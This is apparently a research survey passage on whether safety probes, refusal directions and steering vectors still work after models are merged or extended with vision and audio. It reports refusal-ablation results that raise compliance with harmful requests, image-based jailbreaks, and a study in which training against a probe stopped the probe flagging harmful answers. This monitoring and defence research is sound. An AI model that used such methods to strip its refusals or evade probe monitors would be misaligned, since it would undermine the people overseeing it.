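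Yang and colleagues correct the merged model with a small module for each task, which estimates the difference between the merged activation and the parent's and subtracts it. Training the module requires the parent model but no labels. *SurgeryV2* (2024) extends the correction from the final layer to every layer. An operator could try a similar correction on the activations a monitor reads, much as Duan mapped fine-tuned activations back to the original model's. Such a map could undo a rotation or a change of scale, but it could not recover a signal that the merge had buried in noise.

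### Tracing features into a merged language model

In the closest experiment to a direct test, Horn and Elliott (2024, *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*) trained a very small, one-layer transformer on English and Python. They fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories, then merged the two by spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between the parents' weights instead of a straight line.

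A separate sparse autoencoder was trained on each model, and a feature counted as surviving if its activations correlated above 0.8 with those of a feature in the next model. In the merged model, 1,210 features matched a feature in at least one parent. Of these, 481 were already in the original model and 729 had first appeared during fine-tuning. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 features, so only around 7 percent of the merged model's features had a match in a parent.

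That share probably understates how much survived, because separately trained autoencoders often learn different features even from identical activations, as Paulo and Belrose found. Running a parent's autoencoder on the merged model would have avoided this problem, but Horn and Elliott did not do this. Many of the surviving features tracked punctuation and formatting, and one responded to variable assignment in all four models. A feature for Python exceptions disappeared during the Lua fine-tuning, before the merge. None of the features Horn and Elliott describe concerned safety.

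### How merging affects safety behaviour

Researchers know more about how merged models behave than about their activations. Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that one misaligned parent model can make a merged model less safe, even when the other parents are aligned.

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges from three chat models. They added either a mathematics adapter or an uncensored model's weight changes, using four merging methods and five strengths, and tested each merge on 400 harmful requests. They counted a response as harmful only if two separate classifiers labelled it harmful.

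| Chat model | Harmful responses before merging | With mathematics | With uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 51 to 65% | 51 to 65% |

The apparent improvement from merging Qwen and Llama with a mathematics model is mostly a scoring error involving requests for copyrighted text. The mathematics merge still did no visible harm in those two models, but in Mistral it did about as much harm as the uncensored merge. In Qwen and Llama, harmful responses rose steadily with the uncensored model's share of the merge. This would be expected if the refusal feature shrank in proportion, but Ma and colleagues did not measure activations. A monitor for harmful requests might still work in such a merge, even if the model no longer refuses them.

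Each of these merges combines a chat model with one set of weight changes, so the results don't show how changes from several specialist models interact. The choice of merging method made a difference of at most 3.5 percentage points. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which merges selected layers to restore safety, found more variation between methods. Plain averaging and averaging after randomly dropping some weight changes gave similar results, but TIES, which drops small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts, was inconsistent and sometimes made models more harmful.

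Merging can also make a model safer. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports that interpolating between the weight changes from domain training and those from alignment made medical and financial versions of Llama 3 substantially safer, with little or no loss of skill. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety caused by fine-tuning. However, in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), as an assistant was merged further back towards its base model, its scores on a test of toxic text worsened towards the base model's level, while its scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed.

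### Equal weights without equal influence

In the averaging table, both parents' directions had the same length. Real fine-tuning runs can change a model by very different amounts, as Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) show in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, one to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-point scale and the other to refuse jailbreaks, then merged them with equal weights. DARE-TIES, one of their four merging methods, randomly deletes some weight changes and enlarges the rest before applying TIES.

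| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged, plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged, SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merged, TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged, DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

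Every merged model kept refusal and lost grading. The two sets of weight changes were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusal changes were four to five times as large in every layer. When two perpendicular changes are averaged and one is 4.5 times as long as the other, the result has a cosine of 0.98 with the longer change and 0.22 with the shorter.

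Refusal training had used about 29 times as many examples, so Choudhary and colleagues repeated it with an equal number. Three of the merging methods still produced correct grades at most 10.5 percent of the time. DARE-TIES reached 20.0 percent, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2 percent. The number of training examples therefore seems to matter, although it doesn't explain the whole loss.

Choudhary and colleagues describe the result as refusal overwriting recognition, but they measured only what the model writes. The original model graded 0.3 percent of prompts correctly, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four grades, so it was probably not answering in the required format. A merged model that refuses instead of printing a grade would also score near zero, even if its activations still separated mild prompts from dangerous ones. One could check this by applying a probe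 from the grading model to each merged model and also training a new probe on each.

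## Language models extended with vision

Unlike fine-tuning and merging, which change a model's weights but leave its input as text, adding vision changes the input and can also change the weights. A probe or steering vector from the text model then has to work on activations produced by images.

### Two changes at once

Developers commonly build a vision-language model by attaching an image encoder and a projector to an existing language model, as Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Developers then train the combined model on images and text, sometimes keeping the language model's weights frozen.

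Write $h_D(x)$ for the text model's activation on prompt $x$, $h_R(x)$ for the extended model's activation on the same text, and $h_R(x, i)$ for its activation when image $i$ comes with the text. The total change splits into two parts:

$$h_R(x,i) - h_D(x) = \big[h_R(x) - h_D(x)\big] + \big[h_R(x,i) - h_R(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new weights, and the second is the effect of the image. If the developer froze the language model, the first bracket is zero. A copied probe then gives every text-only prompt the same score as before, and only prompts with images can cause new errors.

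The image input seems to cause most of the loss of safety. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe, a set of harmful written requests that can be answered without seeing the harmless pictures paired with them. Another language model judged 1.9 percent of LLaVA's answers unsafe when it received only the text, and 61.5 percent when it received the picture as well, with the same weights. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, cite studies in which the language model inside a vision-language model was hardly less safe than the original, though another group attributes the loss of safety to forgetting during the vision training.

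### Vectors from the text backbone

Gan and colleagues computed steering vectors in three text-only models and added them to vision-language models built on those models. They extracted the vectors, which represent visual concepts such as spatial relations and counting, from a small set of sentences in three ways. Mean shift, the standard method, takes the difference between the mean activations on words that express the concept and on other words. The probe method uses the weights of a linear probe trained to separate the same two groups. The third method averages the sparse autoencoder features most active on the concept words, after a language model has discarded irrelevant ones.

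The table shows accuracy on questions about spatial relations in images when the researchers added each vector at the text tokens. The last column gives accuracy with the best of 30 written instructions.

| Model | Text backbone | No steering | Mean shift | Probe | Autoencoder features | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | Gemma 2 2B | 76.0% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 82.0% | 74.0% |
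| PaliGemma2-10B | Gemma 2 9B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 75.3% |

Mean shift worked best in all three models, raising scores by up to 7.3 points. Counting improved less. The largest gain was 3.3 points, from autoencoder features in PaliGemma2-3B, and mean shift gained at most 2.7. The scores differ by multiples of two thirds of a point, which suggests the test had about 150 questions, so a gain of 7.3 points would be 11 more correct answers.

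In another test, the researchers took a "red" feature from an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B and added it to PaliGemma2-10B's activations at the image tokens of a yellow-orange picture. As they increased the strength, the model's most likely answer for the colour changed to orange and then to red. A vector from the text model can therefore change how the extended model interprets an image. But these are all perception tasks, and they don't show that a refusal vector would still work after the extension.

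Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026) provide more direct evidence on refusal in *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?* They computed the refusal direction in the text-only Llama 3.1 8B and projected it, unchanged, out of the activations of LLaVA-Mini, a vision-language descendant. This weakened refusal as much as projecting out LLaVA-Mini's own direction did. When projected onto the space spanned by LLaVA-Mini's own refusal directions from seven layers, the copied direction kept 0.77 of its length, while almost all random directions kept less than 0.07. Together with InferAligner's success in LLaVA using a vector from Llama 2 Chat, this suggests that refusal directions can still work after vision is added to a model.

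Han and colleagues also looked for directions outside the language model, in the image encoder and projector of a Llama vision model. They contrasted harmful and harmless images at these components and removed the resulting directions there. This had little effect on refusal at the strength they chose in advance, though a stronger edit at the encoder had some. Removing the text-based direction inside the language model had a large effect. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the directions come from different contrasts. Still, an operator moving a text-based tool should probably start with the language model's layers.

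### How an image moves the activations

LLaVA answers many more harmful requests when an image is present. If the refusal direction survives, this must have another cause. Liu et al. and Zou et al. both propose that the image moves activations out of the region where text-based refusal works.

Liu and colleagues plotted last-layer activations from three vision-language models. Prompts with images formed a separate cluster from prompts without them, even when the image was blank. A blank image also reduced safety about as much as a real one. On VLSafe, adding a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers to 56.9 percent. LLaVA-1.5-13B's rate was 38.5 percent with blank images, compared with 31.8 percent with the original pictures.

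Zou and colleagues measured the movement along a safety direction. They paired each prompt containing an image with a text version that replaced the image with a caption, and trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe requests in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy in middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Text with captions | Text with captions | about 90% |
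| Text with captions | Text with images | about 60% |
| Text with images | Text with images | about 65% |

The text-trained probe classified about 95 percent of safe image prompts as safe, but it also classified about 70 percent of unsafe ones as safe. Retraining on image prompts recovered only about a sixth of the lost accuracy, whereas Duan's retrained probes recovered almost all the accuracy lost to fine-tuning. In these two early models, much of the problem therefore seems to be that the last token lacks information about harm that a linear probe can read. The model may never have extracted that information from the picture, in which case translating the probe better would not help.

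Unsafe requests that got past the model's refusals had moved further towards the safe side, on average, than those it refused. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the pictures in the two groups also differed.

### Undoing all or part of the shift

Liu and colleagues call their correction CMRM, short for Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation. The system runs the request three times: with its real image ($h_o$), with a meaningless image ($h_c$) and as text alone ($h_t$). It then computes

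$$h' = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

The meaningless image shows how far any image would move the activation, and the correction moves it back by that amount. A version that needs less computation replaces each prompt's difference with one vector per layer, the first principal component of many such differences. Both versions change the last token's activation at every layer. The paper's final formula subtracts the vector instead of adding it, which contradicts the derivation, so the sign is worth checking when implementing CMRM.

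ShiftDC, the method of Zou and colleagues, removes only the part of the shift that affects safety. Let $s$ be the average activation for safe text prompts minus the average for unsafe ones, and let $\hat{s}$ be $s$ scaled to length 1. With $h_o$ for the activation with the image and $h_t$ now for the activation with the caption,

$$h' = h_o - \big(\hat{s} \cdot (h_o - h_t)\big)\,\hat{s}$$

This correction gives the activation the same component along $\hat{s}$ as the text version and leaves the components orthogonal to $\hat{s}$ unchanged.

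In the earlier toy model, the probe reads the first coordinate and its boundary is at 2.5. A harmful request has activation (4, 1) as text, (2, 4) with a blank image and (2, 6) with its real image. The probe gives the real-image version a score of −0.5, so it classifies the request as harmless. CMRM with $\alpha = 1$ moves this activation to (4, 3), and ShiftDC moves it to (4, 6) if the caption version is also at (4, 1). Both restore the original score of 1.5, but ShiftDC keeps the whole change in the second coordinate, which may hold information about the image.

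The next table gives Liu and colleagues' results for CMRM, as the percentage of unsafe answers on VLSafe with its original pictures.

| Model | Text only | With image | CMRM, one vector per layer | CMRM, separate vector for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9% | 61.5% | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7% | 31.8% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.1% | 57.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

CMRM brought the models close to their text-only safety. It lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on a test of science questions by about 2 points and the 13B model's score by at most half a point. In one comparison, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 4.3 percent of the time when all 32 layers were corrected and 16.9 percent of the time when only layers 5 to 24 were. A vector computed from VLSafe also lowered the unsafe rate on a separate set of jailbreak prompts, from 21.5 to 6.1 percent.

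VLSafe suits CMRM well because the harm is in the text and the picture is irrelevant. Zou and colleagues emphasize attacks that pair a harmless question, such as how to make "this product", with a picture of a bomb. The text alone would not trigger a refusal, so moving the activation back towards its text-only value might not help. ShiftDC adds a caption to the text version so that it includes the content of the picture. Zou and colleagues report that ShiftDC made five vision-language models at least as safe as their language backbones without harming visual reasoning.

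### An audit with controls of equal size

These methods also need to be compared with random vectors of equal length. Yin, Bodin and colleagues made this comparison in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (July 2026). They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B at three layers each, giving 15 model-layer combinations. They took attacks from four benchmarks and kept only prompts that the model refused when given as text.

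For each prompt $x$ they took the activation with a harmless image minus the activation without one, $\Delta h(x)$. They scaled these differences to length 1 and averaged them to get a direction $\hat{u}$. The defence subtracts this direction at a single layer, with the length of the prompt's own shift:

$$h' = h - \lVert \Delta h(x) \rVert\, \hat{u}$$

The control subtracts a random vector of the same length. In all 15 cells, every prompt's shift had a positive cosine with the average direction. Harmless and jailbreak images also moved activations in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75 between their average shifts. This supports the view that much of the shift comes from the presence of an image rather than its content.

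LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 15.9 percent of 63 held-out attacks. Subtracting the image shift at layer 16 raised this to 61.9 percent, while subtracting the random vector left it unchanged. Across the grid, the image shift did significantly better than the random vector in 13 cells, or 11 after correction for multiple comparisons. The effect grew with depth in all five models. Refusal rose by 6 to 29 percentage points at the earliest layers and by 54 to 79 at the latest.

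The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Two other runs of the same defence in the same LLaVA condition gave refusal rates of 34.9 and 32.5 percent. Yin and colleagues attribute the first result to mixing calibration prompts with held-out ones, but including calibration prompts would normally improve a method's results. The second came from a test of different strengths, in which refusal kept rising to 72.5 percent at double strength, so the standard setting is not on the plateau that the paper describes.

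The results depend even more on how refusals are scored. The main results come from counting standard refusal phrases. When a language model judged the answers instead, it labelled 81 to 95 percent of them as refusals before any defence was applied, so by its labels there was little lost refusal to restore. The average gain across the cells fell from 41 points to 8, though the image shift still beat the random vector in 13 cells.

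Yin and colleagues then compared five methods. The last three columns show the number of cells in which no other method was better on both refusal and accuracy on picture questions. Several methods can qualify in the same cell.

| Method | Average rise in refusals | Average accuracy lost | LLaVA-1.5 (6 cells) | Qwen (6 cells) | Pixtral (3 cells) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the image shift | 21.9 points | 0.1 points | 4 | 0 | 3 |
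| Instruction to ignore the image | 26.7 points | 1.4 points | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| "CMRM-like" vector | 17.1 points | 0.1 points | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "ShiftDC-like" vector | 25.9 points | 0.6 points | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Random vector | −1.0 points | 0.7 points | 0 | 0 | 2 |

No method did best in every case. The written instruction did best in Qwen2.5-VL, where it more than doubled refusals in two of the three cells with no measured loss of accuracy, but it barely helped LLaVA. The ShiftDC-like vector did best in Qwen2-VL-2B and lowered refusals in one Pixtral cell. A random vector qualified in two cells, so small differences in the counts are weak evidence. Differences in accuracy below about 2 points are within the noise.

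The defences were also weakest when most of the harmful content was in the image, as in MM-SafetyBench. Subtracting the image shift raised refusals from 4.6 to only 22.0 percent on that benchmark, and from 44.0 to 70.0 percent on JailBreakV.

### Baselines that differ from the originals

The audit's labels are misleading. Its CMRM-like vector is the difference between average activations for text prompts that the model refused and those it answered, with no image involved. The original CMRM compares the same request with and without a meaningless image, which makes it much closer to the audit's image-shift method, except that CMRM uses all layers instead of one.

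The audit's ShiftDC-like vector also differs from the original method. It is the average shift from jailbreak images minus the average shift from harmless ones, whereas ShiftDC removes the component of each prompt's shift along a direction computed from safe and unsafe text. That direction resembles the audit's CMRM-like vector more than its ShiftDC-like one. The audit's rankings therefore compare several reasonable directions, but they don't establish whether CMRM or ShiftDC is better.

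The image-shift and CMRM-like methods have identical accuracy, to three decimals, in all 15 cells of both accuracy tests, although their refusal rates usually differ. Two different vectors would be unlikely to produce such exact matches. Perhaps the accuracy runs used the same vector for both methods, in which case the CMRM-like method's effect on accuracy is unknown.

Yin and colleagues also found a positive cosine between the text-only refusal direction and the image shift in all 15 cells, with a mean of 0.35 and a range of 0.17 to 0.65. They conclude that researchers working on text refusal and on image defences have been studying overlapping structure. The overlap is partial, since a cosine of 0.35 accounts for only 12 percent of a vector's squared length. Their sign test gives a probability of about 0.00003, but it treats the cells as independent even though they come from only five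 models.

The sign of the cosine is harder to interpret, because Yin and colleagues' definition of the text direction leaves unclear which way it points. If it points from answered prompts to refused ones, a positive cosine means that images push activations towards refusal, the opposite of what Zou and colleagues found. Yin and colleagues read the shared axis as running from refusal to compliance, which fits their result that subtracting the text direction increased refusals.

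### Equal width without shared ancestry

LLaVA-1.5-13B descends from Llama 2 and Pixtral-12B from Mistral, but both have width 5,120. Yin and colleagues moved the image-shift direction between them unchanged at three layers, using 20 attack prompts for each test.

| Recipient | Refusals, no steering | Own direction | Other model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 15 to 30% | 70 to 90% | 0 to 15% |
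| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40% | 45 to 55% | 40% |

Neither direction transferred. Their cosines were between 0.007 and 0.038, while random directions of this width typically have cosines of about ±0.014. The result for Pixtral is clearer because its own direction worked well, whereas LLaVA's own direction had little effect. The failed transfers are what one would expect without inherited coordinates. The audit did not test models that share a language backbone, so its results don't conflict with the successful copy from Llama 3.1 to LLaVA-Mini.

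### Text directions in newer models

Much of the evidence so far comes from LLaVA-1.5, whose language model had weak safety training. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested five newer models. They computed each refusal direction from text prompts run through the vision-language model itself, so their experiments isolate the effect of the images from that of the new weights.

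The first method strengthened each activation's component along the refusal direction. This made the models refuse more unsafe images, but also many safe ones. When applied at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, it made the model refuse to caption 96.4 percent of safe images. The activations for safe and unsafe images both had large components along the refusal direction.

Their method, MARS, first measures what any image adds. It averages the activations for randomly coloured images to get $\mu$, and then steers only if the rest of the activation points towards refusal. With $\hat{d}$ for the refusal direction at length 1, the rule is essentially

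$$h' = \begin{cases} h + r\,\hat{d} & \text{if } (h - \mu) \cdot \hat{d} > 0 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the distance from the centred activation to the nearer of two averages, one for refused and one for accepted text prompts. MARS steers at one layer, which it chooses using text prompts and the coloured images. It needs no unsafe images, and 8 coloured images worked almost as well as 128.

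The table shows refusals when the models had to caption images. MMMU-Pro is a test of visual reasoning.

| Model | Unsafe images, before | Unsafe images, MARS | Safe images, MARS | Safe images, without subtracting $\mu$ | MMMU-Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 26.5%, 26.6% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% | 99.2% | 34.8%, 34.8% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% | 63.9% | 36.5%, 36.5% |
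| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 39.3%, 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% | 5.3% | 35.6%, 24.5% |

A direction computed from text can make a model selectively refuse images even when the accompanying request is harmless. In Molmo2, the method was usable only after subtracting $\mu$, because without that step the model refused nearly everything. Qwen3.5 lost 11 points on MMMU-Pro and 12.6 on an easier version of the test, a large drop that D'Incà and colleagues call modest over-refusal.

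MARS also raised the refusal rate for unsafe videos paired with harmless-sounding requests, from 28.8 to 88.2 percent in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7 to 11.9 percent in InternVL 3.5. Even in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which refused only 33 of the 100 malicious text prompts used to compute the direction, MARS raised refusals by about 30 percentage points.

These results seem to contradict Zou and colleagues, who found that images make requests look safer. The two groups tested different models and measured from different starting points. D'Incà and colleagues measured the raw component along the refusal direction, while Zou and colleagues checked which side of the boundary between safe and unsafe text the activation fell on. In the toy model, the average harmless prompt at (1, 1) has a positive component along the harmful direction but is well on the harmless side of the boundary at 2.5. An image could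 likewise leave activations with a positive component on the safe side of the boundary.

For a copied probe, subtracting $\mu$ amounts to changing the threshold on image prompts:

$$w \cdot (h - \mu) + b = w \cdot h + (b - w \cdot \mu)$$

This correction does not change the AUC among image prompts. An operator can use coloured images to correct a monitor that flags every image or none, but this does not help if the probe ranks unsafe images no higher than safe ones.

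### Harm that comes from the image

Some requests are harmful only when a picture and text are combined. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) found that directions that detect such harm with an AUC of up to 0.99 do not necessarily control refusal.

A method that uses only text directions may also miss unsafe features specific to images. Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, compute separate directions at text and image tokens. With $C_m$ and $C_b$ for the covariance matrices of activations on malicious and benign inputs, they solve

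$$C_m u = \lambda\, C_b u$$

and keep the directions $u$ with the largest $\lambda$, along which malicious inputs vary most relative to benign ones. Removing both sets of directions in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision lowered the success rate of attacks from between 25 and 40 percent to below 10 percent, and general performance fell by 2 to 8 percent. Unlike MARS, this method needs malicious images.

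Vision also gives models a new reason to refuse, since a picture may not contain the answer to a question. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for such refusals from unanswerable questions that InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL had either refused or tried to answer. They compared it with random directions and directions from shuffled labels. The effect was small, but the direction still worked when they changed the prompt's instructions, and it didn't make the models refuse to describe ordinary pictures. Because these questions are harmless, an operator who only counts refusals could mistake this behaviour for safety.

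### Audio models

Han and colleagues ran similar tests on models that accept sound. In Qwen2-Audio, removing a text-based refusal direction inside the language model weakened refusal of both written and spoken requests, while removing a direction computed at the audio projector had almost no effect. Directions from related Qwen models also worked in Qwen2-Audio and in Qwen2.5-Omni, which handles several kinds of input. In DeSTA, another audio model, projecting the direction out had a weak effect, and replacing the component along it with its average value on harmless prompts worked better.

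The spoken requests were computer-generated readings of a standard set of harmful prompts, so the harm was in the words rather than the tone of voice or background sounds. The experiments also only removed refusal, so an operator who wants to use a text vector to strengthen an audio model's refusals would still need to test whether the model starts refusing ordinary speech. Uncorrected text directions caused some vision models to refuse many safe pictures.

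## Which measurements predict whether an intervention will transfer

Before moving a safety tool, an operator may want to know whether a direct copy will work and, if not, whether a learned map would help. An operator with many probes must also decide which ones to recheck first after an update. Anyone with the recipient model and labelled prompts can test the tool directly, so a predictor is useful only if it requires less than that test does.

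| Measurement | What it could predict | What it needs from the recipient | Labelled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of update, layer, and the probe's record on the donor | Which probes to recheck first | Nothing | Yes, including results from earlier updates |
| Cosine between the two models' directions | Direct copy | Activations | Yes, in both models |
| Agreement between a copied probe's scores in the two models | Direct copy of a probe | Activations on the same prompts | No |
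| CKA, or $R^2$ on new prompts | Learned map | Activations on the same prompts | No |
| Stitching loss | Learned map, mainly for steering | Activations and runs of the later layers | No, if the task is predicting text |

Comparing a probe's scores on the same unlabelled prompts in both models can catch a fault that CKA misses, because CKA ignores a shift shared by all prompts. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained a model against a fixed probe. The probe's average score fell for both harmful and benign answers until the probe no longer flagged the harmful ones, although the two groups remained separable.

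### Ranking probes before running the new model

Duan tested whether one can predict which probes will fail without running the updated model. The study used four standard regression methods to predict the change in AUC from four kinds of input: a description of the case (model, monitor, update and layer), the probe's accuracy and calibration on the original model, signs of fragility such as a narrow margin above the minimum AUC, and geometric measures such as the distance between the two classes' averages.

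Because the kind of update already explains a lot of the change, Duan compared the learned predictors with eight lookup tables. Each table predicts a change by averaging the changes in similar past cases, such as those with the same update, layer and monitor. If no past case matches that combination, the table uses cases that match part of it.

Each test held out one group of cases and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in that group. Duan decided in advance that the learned predictor had to beat the best lookup table by at least 0.05 in two of the four tests.

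| Held out | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.053 |
| One update family | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.136 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.026 |

The learned predictor passed three tests but failed the one in which Duan held out a model. The study included only two models, so in that test the predictor had to learn from one and predict results for the other.

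The result for update families is probably too favourable. Duan counts LoRA adapters and the same adapters folded into the weights as two families, although they damage almost exactly the same probes. When one is held out, its near-duplicate stays in the training data. The learned predictor's inputs include each update's purpose, which could help it match the held-out family to its duplicate. The lookup tables don't include this information. Duan also chose the best predictor from 16 combinations of method and inputs, but the best lookup table from only eight. This matters for the monitor test, where the predictor cleared the margin by 0.003.

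Most of the predictive power came from the description of the case, which reached a correlation of 0.669 on its own. Adding the probe's original performance raised the correlation to 0.678, then adding the signs of fragility raised it to 0.681, and finally adding the geometric measures raised it to 0.703. The gain from geometry, 0.022, was the largest of the three but still small. An operator without a trained predictor could do fairly well with a simple rule, such as checking privacy probes first after fine-tuning and leaving quantized models until last.

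Duan recommends the predictor for triage, not certification. When an operator could recheck only 30 percent of the cells, using the predictor to choose them found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. Checking the same number of cells at random would find about 30 percent of these drops. If the 38 points are relative to random checks, the predictor would find about 68 percent at best and miss nearly a third.

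The forecasts are also too imprecise to establish that an individual probe will still work on the new model. Their average error was 0.024 in AUC, about half the size of a large drop. The predictor uses no data from the new model, so it gives the same forecast for any two adapters that fit the same description. Duan's three safety adapters, which differed only in random seed, would get the same forecast despite their different effects.

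A forecast could use the actual training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, put worked answers from a planned fine-tuning set into the original model's prompt and recorded which sparse autoencoder features changed most. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a mathematics dataset, 57 of the top 100 features were also among the 100 that changed most after real fine-tuning. The researchers then scored other subjects by how strongly each subject involved the predicted features. Across subjects, these scores correlated with the actual changes in accuracy at above 0.7. One could use the same forecast to recheck probes that rely on those features, but Zhang and colleagues tested only task performance.

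### Cosine between donor and recipient directions

The angle between two models' safety directions has so far been a poor predictor of whether a probe will transfer. Tsatsos copied probes from all four base models into their instruction-tuned and distilled descendants. In the two descendants whose safety direction had rotated least, by 17 degrees, AUC rose by 0.006 and 0.027. In the distilled models, where the rotations were much larger, it changed by at most 0.011. Tsatsos concludes that measuring transfer directly is better. However, all eight copied probes worked, so the experiment could not show whether a much larger angle predicts failure. In the toy model, a rotation of 35 degrees would lower AUC only from 0.983 to 0.959.

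The cosine also depends on how the activations are scaled. Within one of Tsatsos's model families, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model made the cosine much more stable. Cosines from papers that scale activations differently may therefore not be comparable.

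For steering, the cosine similarity between two models' directions predicted transfer in some cases but not others. Truthfulness directions had high cosines between base models and assistants, and they transferred well. The image-shift directions of LLaVA and Pixtral were nearly perpendicular, and they did not transfer. However, the refusal direction of Llama's base model had a very low cosine with those of both descendants, and its vector worked well in one and hardly at all in the other.

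In two related studies, alignment between steering vectors did not reliably predict transfer. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compared vectors computed from text and from images in models that generate both. Over 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the cosine between the two vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with how well steering transferred. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) moved vectors between datasets within the same model. In Gemma 3 12B, one vector transferred without aligning with the others, while in Qwen3.5 9B the vectors aligned moderately but had little effect.

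A steering vector can lose its effect even when it stays almost intact in the weights, so checking that it is still there is not enough to show that it still works. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers wrote a steering vector into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning never undid more than 2 percent of the edit, but the behaviour sometimes reverted substantially.

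More fundamentally, computing the cosine requires a direction from the recipient. An operator who has the labelled prompts to compute that direction can use them to test the copied probe or train a new one. For steering, a cosine near 1 means the recipient already has nearly the same vector, so there is little reason to borrow the donor's. Borrowing is most useful when the recipient's own vector is poor, as in InferAligner's specialized models. In that case, a low cosine does not prove that the donor's vector will fail.

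Another measurement estimates whether a concept responds to steering at all, and it doesn't require access to the recipient. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how closely a concept lines up with a model's output. Scores computed in Gemma had rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88 with steering effects in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. A low score suggests that a concept is a bad candidate for steering in either model, but a high score does not show that the donor's particular vector will work in the recipient.

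### A refusal signal at another layer

Comparing directions at one fixed layer can also mislead. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) computed refusal directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from prompts in English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The study compares languages within one model rather than different models, but the measurement problem is the same.

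At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the directions, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01. But the Bashkir direction aligned best with English at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at about layers 20 to 25. An operator who checked only layer 30 might conclude that the model has no comparable refusal signal in Bashkir. Ivanova did not test steering with directions from the other layers, so it is unclear whether they would work.

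Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it also cannot predict transfer that works only one way. Projecting out the English direction raised compliance with harmful Bashkir requests from 88 to 98 percent, about four fifths of the possible increase. Projecting out the Bashkir direction raised compliance with English requests only from 5 to 6 percent.

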